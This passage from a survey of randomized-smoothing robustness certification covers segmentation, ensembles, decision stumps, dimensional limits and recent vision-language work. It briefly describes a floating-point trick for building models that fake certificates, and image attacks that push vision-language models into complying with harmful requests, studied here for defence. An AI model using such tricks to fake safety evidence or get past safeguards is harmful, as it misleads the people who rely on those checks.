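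This certificate does not follow from the 2020 theorem, which covers only transformations whose parameters add. Rotations in three dimensions do not meet this condition, because their combined result depends on their order, while a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For example, turning a book by 90° about a vertical axis and then by 90° about a horizontal one leaves it in a different position than making the same turns in the opposite order. The difference is small for small angles. For two 10° turns about perpendicular axes, it is a rotation of about 1.7°. The reported radii may therefore be nearly right, but a certificate needs a proof that accounts for this difference. The gap is more serious for another proposal in the appendix, which uses the same formula with a radius large enough to cover every possible rotation.

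In *TPC*, a method for certifying models of 3D points, Chu, Li and Li (2022) show that 3D rotations combine into other rotations but their parameters do not add. The parameters do add for rotations about one fixed axis, and the 2020 theorem applies to those. Chu, Li and Li describe the 2021 segmentation paper as covering only fixed-axis rotations, although its appendix claims broader coverage. For rotations about arbitrary axes, they developed a separate sampling method with its own error bound, and certified 69.2% accuracy for any rotation of up to 10° in models that give one label to a whole object.

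### Later work on segmentation

SegCertify certifies each pixel as if the attacker could devote the entire alteration to it, but one altered image has to change all the targeted labels at once. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses this constraint to obtain stronger guarantees. The method divides the image into a grid and, to label one cell, adds less noise nearby and more noise far away. A linear program then uses each label's certified sensitivity to changes in each region to bound how many labels a single attack could change. In one comparison, counting robust pixels separately gave no guarantees beyond a radius of 0.45, while the linear program gave guarantees up to 1.15.

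The drawback of localized smoothing is that each grid cell needs its own noisy copies of the image. With a grid of 15 cells and equal numbers of samples per pixel, it did better than SegCertify for the more accurate models, but it processed 15 times as many images. When Schuchardt and colleagues had both methods process the same total number of images, SegCertify was mostly better, except for some of the most accurate models.

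*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) addressed the loss of accuracy from noise. Its method, DenoiseCertify, passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, before segmenting it. The method can therefore use segmentation networks trained only on clean images. A single denoising step worked better than many, because repeated steps added content that wasn't in the original image. In one example, a flower pot and a person reading disappeared.

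Laousy and colleagues report that DenoiseCertify is on average 21 percentage points more accurate than SegCertify, but part of this gain depends on their choice of baseline. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.5, they compared DenoiseCertify with SegCertify at full resolution, which scored 34%. SegCertify had already scored 86% at half resolution on the same 100 images, while DenoiseCertify's best result was 68%. The denoiser worked on images of 256 by 256 pixels, so large photographs lost detail. The gain is more convincing on Pascal Context, where DenoiseCertify reached 54% at σ = 0.5, against 36% for SegCertify at its best resolution, although DenoiseCertify also used a stronger segmentation network.

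Abstentions are another weakness, especially at the edges of objects. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19% of boundary pixels and 5% of the others. The votes at an unstable pixel often split between related classes, such as car and truck. The paper's method, AdaptiveCertify, can then certify the broader label "vehicle" instead of abstaining. It uses the first batch of samples to decide how broad each pixel's label should be and tests that label on the second batch, so the statistical guarantee still holds.

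Broader labels are easier to certify but less informative, so Anani and colleagues introduced a score that gives them less credit. For example, a correct label covering four of the 19 Cityscapes classes earns 0.53 points instead of 1. At σ = 0.5, AdaptiveCertify reduced abstentions on Cityscapes from 26% to 15% but raised this score only from 0.41 to 0.44.

The same group later applied SegCertify to attribution methods, which try to explain a classifier's answer by scoring how much each pixel contributed to it. Tiny changes to the image can alter these scores drastically even if the answer stays the same. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) label the highest-scoring pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". This turns the explanation into a segmentation with two classes, so Fischer and colleagues' theorem applies to it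 directly. A certified pixel keeps its label under any alteration of the image within the radius. Because a stable explanation can still be wrong about how the classifier reached its answer, they also test whether removing the certified pixels reduces the classifier's confidence. Of 12 attribution methods tested on five ImageNet models, LRP and RISE offered the best balance of robustness and usefulness.

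*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by using a network whose output can change by no more than its input does, measured in ℓ2 distance. The gap between a pixel's two highest class scores shows how large an alteration its label can withstand. Adding up these amounts, starting with the weakest pixel, bounds how many labels one attack can change. On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the method guaranteed 77% accuracy at a radius of 0.17, using one run of the network and about 0.1 seconds. SegCertify needed about a minute per image and reached 85% with 120 runs, but only 39% with 60. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that their networks struggle to match smoothing when it can use many samples.

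## Later smoothing papers and the standing of the approach, 2022–2026

In 2022, Fischer and Vechev published three more smoothing papers with Miklós Horváth and Mark Niklas Müller, returning to models that give one label per input. Their methods enlarge the certified radius, recover accuracy on unaltered images and, for one simple type of model, remove the need for sampling.

### Averaging several networks

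The certified radius depends on how consistently the base model votes for its top class. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, made the votes more consistent by using several networks as the base model. The networks share an architecture and training method and differ only in their random starting point. For each noisy copy of the input, the base model averages the networks' class scores and votes for the class with the highest average. The 2019 theorem still applies because it holds for any base model.

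To see why this helps, take one image and two classes, and let the margin be the score of the right class minus the score of the other. Over the random noise, a network's margin has mean m and standard deviation s. Averaging k similar networks leaves the mean at m, but their fluctuations partly cancel. If the margins of any two networks have correlation ζ, the variance of the average is

s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

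Horváth and colleagues found that a normal distribution fits the margins well. This gives p_A = Φ(m/s), so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals σm/s and grows as the standard deviation s shrinks. If ζ is 0.5 and a single network has a radius of 1.0σ, averaging three networks raises the radius to 1.22σ and averaging ten raises it to 1.35σ, but no number of networks can exceed 1.41σ. If m is negative, averaging instead makes the model misclassify more consistently.

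Horváth and colleagues measured the benefit by the average certified radius, the mean over all test images, counting zero for images the model gets wrong or abstains on. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, ten networks trained on noisy images raised this average from 0.535 to 0.648, a gain of 21%. They report overall gains of 5–21% for 3 to 10 networks, although their results include a gain of only 3% for networks also trained adversarially.

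Ten networks take ten times as much computation per noisy copy, so the paper also introduces two shortcuts. If the user chooses the radius in advance, the procedure starts with 100 copies and moves on to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only if the result is still unclear, with a correction for the repeated tests. If the first five networks agree on a noisy copy, the other five do not run. Together, the shortcuts made certification 10 to 67 times faster, depending on the radius.

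### Average certified radius as a measure

Müller and Vechev later co-wrote a critique of the measure behind these percentages, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares two models at σ = 1 on a test set with two equally common classes. One model always gives the same answer, so its votes are unanimous and it is right half the time. The other gives the right answer on every image, with 90% of the votes. With 100 samples per image, the better model has a slightly higher average radius, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 samples, the constant model leads by 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead for any larger number.

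The radius grows very quickly as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76, so training methods can improve their average radius by concentrating on easy images. To demonstrate this, Sun and colleagues discarded hard images during training and emphasized easy ones. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, their model had the highest average radius of all the methods they compared, but it classified only 59% of images correctly, against 69% for ordinary training on noisy images.

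They list the ensemble paper among seven that claimed state-of-the-art results based on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius. This weakens the paper's claim to have beaten other methods, but the case for ensembles largely holds. On CIFAR-10, ten networks trained on noisy images had higher certified accuracy than one at every radius listed, for example 49.8% against 42.2% at a radius of 0.5. The problem is clearer with the adversarially trained networks on ImageNet. Using three instead of one raised certified accuracy from 14.4% to 18.8% at a radius of 3.5 but lowered it from 38.6% to 36.0% at 0.5, and the average still rose by 5%.

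Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, as Cohen and colleagues did in 2019. When the number of samples varies, they suggest reporting how p_A is distributed over the test set.

### Choosing between a robust and an accurate model

Training on noisy images makes a network less accurate on ordinary ones. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) reduces this loss of accuracy by pairing a smoothed model with an ordinary network that is more accurate but has no guarantee. A selector sends an image to the smoothed model if the noise-trained network's confidence is concentrated on a few classes, and to the ordinary network otherwise.

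An attacker could try to alter an image just enough to send it to the unprotected network, so the selector is also a smoothed model with its own certified radius. When it chooses the smoothed model, the system returns that model's answer with the smaller of the two radii. When it chooses the ordinary network, the answer has no certificate. If the selector's vote is too close, the system answers only if both models agree.

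A threshold controls how often the selector chooses the smoothed model. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, it had the following effect:

| Images sent to the smoothed model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 0% |
| 45% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 64% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| 78% | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| All | 57.2% | 42.2% |

Giving up 3.4 percentage points of accuracy provides a guarantee for 28% of images. But at that setting more than half of all images have no guarantee, and the 80% figure applies only when there is no attack.

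### Exact votes for decision stumps

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) showed in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* how to compute the vote of an ensemble of decision stumps exactly. A decision stump is a tree with a single split, which compares one input feature with a threshold and returns one of two scores. In a medical model, a stump might return 0.8 if blood pressure is above 140 and 0.2 otherwise. The ensemble averages the scores of many stumps and chooses one class if the average exceeds 0.5 and the other if not.

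The method relies on noise that is independent across features. Suppose one stump returns 0.2 with probability 0.3 and 0.8 with probability 0.7 under noise, while a stump on another feature returns 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. Their sum is 0.6 or 1.1 with probability 0.15 each, and 1.2 or 1.7 with probability 0.35 each. Only 0.6 gives an average below 0.5, so p_A is exactly 0.85 and the radius is 1.04σ.

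With many features there are far too many combinations to list, so Horváth and colleagues use dynamic programming. They first merge all stumps that use the same feature, then round the scores to a grid, typically of 100 values. They then add one feature at a time, storing only the probability of each possible total and not the combinations that produced it. The resulting certificate has no error probability, and its radius is no longer capped at 3.8σ, the maximum that 100,000 samples allow.

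Certifying about 2,000 images of handwritten 2s and 6s took 1.2 seconds. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.8, the method certified 89.6% of them, compared with 23.0% for the best earlier method for tree-based models. It also covers attackers who change both numerical features and categorical ones, such as a person's occupation. For each categorical feature, it calculates the most damage a change could do, then subtracts the largest of these effects. On a credit dataset, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 74% without an attack, 67% when an attacker could change the numerical features by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, and 42% when the attacker could also change one categorical feature.

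The price is generality, since the method can't handle arbitrary ensembles of larger trees, let alone neural networks.

### Fischer's work on deterministic guarantees

Fischer also co-wrote papers on training neural networks for deterministic verification. Training with interval bounds over all allowed alterations makes networks less accurate because the bounds are so loose. The method in *Certified Training* (2022) uses an attack to find a harmful alteration, then computes bounds only for a small box around it. Because the box doesn't cover every allowed alteration, a separate verifier has to check the finished network. On one graphics card, training took about seven hours for CIFAR-10 and two and a half days for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses why training with tighter bounds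 often produces worse networks. One suspected cause is that tighter bounds make the training loss jump abruptly as the network's weights change. Averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights smooths out these jumps, and in many settings the resulting networks outperformed the best earlier ones of the same architecture. Unlike in randomized smoothing, the finished network's predictions don't involve noise.

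Deterministic certification methods have no sampling error and run the network only once per answer, but they are still mostly confined to small networks. Smoothing works on large networks, but it needs many runs per answer and has a small probability of error. Deterministic methods are strongest when the attacker may change every pixel by a small fixed amount, and smoothing is strongest when the ℓ2 size of the whole change is limited.

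### Rounding errors

The proofs behind certificates usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a model that exploits this difference. It subtracts 210/255 from a pixel value, adds it back and checks whether the result exactly equals the original value. In exact arithmetic, every value would pass. On a computer, practically all noisy copies of 210/255 pass, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. Smoothing therefore certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the smoothed model gives the opposite answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

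Using the same trick, they built a model with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes. Each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a model to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance.

Their repair rounds the noisy pixel values to whole colour steps and generates them directly from random integers, which makes the remaining error small enough to bound. If the same noise is reused for all images, the repaired method takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. For the ordinary networks they tested, the repaired certificates were nearly identical to the old ones. The flaw therefore seems more likely to enable fraud than to invalidate published results.

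Rounding errors can also invalidate deterministic certificates. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the certified radii of unmodified models. They found them in up to 15% of cases for an MNIST network certified by a prominent verifier, but less often when they also accounted for rounding in the size of the change to the input. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction.

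### High-dimensional inputs

Some limits of smoothing are mathematical. If an attacker can change each of an image's d values by up to ε, the total ℓ2 distance can reach ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R protects against that attacker only up to ε = R/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, so a radius of 1.0 covers a change of about two thirds of one colour step to each value.

Other kinds of noise do not solve this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that a large class of noise distributions depends on d at least as badly as Gaussian noise. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed that any noise strong enough to protect every base model against this attacker must eventually drown out the image. Using more information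 than the vote share p_A can get around these results, but an early method that did so was 100 times slower, according to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020).

When the attacker is limited to a given ℓ2 distance, the 2019 formula does not depend on the input dimension d, and large images might tolerate more noise, which would allow larger radii. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) attributes this argument to Cohen and colleagues. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) limits the argument by showing that when a class occupies a small region of the input space, too much noise makes the class lose the vote even at the region's centre, and that the largest achievable radius shrinks as the dimension grows.

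### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may amount to "security theater". A certificate gives a distance within which the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. An adversarial example can therefore have a certificate, and a model that gives the same answer to everything can certify every input. An attacker who sees the certified radius also learns how far to move the input. A certificate for small pixel changes may not cover a rotation.

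These points are correct, but a certificate is still useful to the recipient. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the model would have given the same answer to the original. An adversarial example can therefore have a certificate only if the attacker changed the image by at least the certified radius. In practice, however, nobody can tell from the image how much it was changed, and certified radii are often smaller than changes a person would not notice.

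Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" encourages users to neglect other safeguards. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, testing on more realistic data, and comparing methods by the computation they require as well as by certified radius. VNN-COMP, the main competition for neural network verifiers, compares bound-based methods and does not include smoothing.

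### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on the two main drawbacks of smoothing, lost accuracy and repeated runs. To recover accuracy, denoised smoothing removes noise from each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier, as DenoiseCertify does for segmentation. Diffusion models suit this task because they learn to remove noise at many levels, so the method can choose the level that matches σ, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) certify the whole denoising process, from pure noise to finished image, and let it adapt to the input. Their method improved both ordinary and certified accuracy on ImageNet with one way of guiding the process.

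To reduce the number of runs, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling in the space of images with calculations on a much smaller space of probabilities. This cut the computation per certificate nearly tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

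Using the votes better also helps. The standard procedure abstains when the top class has less than half the votes, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a separate estimate for the runner-up can still give a positive radius. For example, if the true shares were 45% and 20%, the 2019 formula would give a radius of 0.36σ.

Researchers have also applied randomized smoothing to models that generate text. Such a model can phrase the same answer in countless ways, so a vote that treated every sentence as its own class would rarely produce a majority. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second model to sort the answers before the vote. It can label them harmful or harmless, match them to a fixed list of robot actions such as "gripper-open", or group those with the same meaning. The certificate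 covers changes to the image that accompanies a prompt, but not to the prompt.

The sorting model can make mistakes. If it confuses two classes with probability ε in either direction and reports a share q for one of them, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.94, so ignoring the mistakes only makes the certificate more cautious. Seferis and colleagues prove this for any q above one half and ε below one half, but they assume that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. A sorting model that misses 10% of harmful answers but never flags a harmless one would label 55% of answers harmless when only 50% are, which overstates the tested model's safety.

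Running a large model 100,000 times per answer is impractical, and Seferis and colleagues calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough, with little loss overall. The loss is greatest when the votes are unanimous, where 100 samples give a certified radius of 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ from 100,000. They tested the method against images designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. They regard smoothing as the state of the art in certification because it works on large networks. Cullen and colleagues describe certification research in general as far from ready for practical use.

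Fischer has since moved to language-model programming, where he co-developed the query language LMQL, and to the security of AI agents, where he co-founded Invariant Labs.
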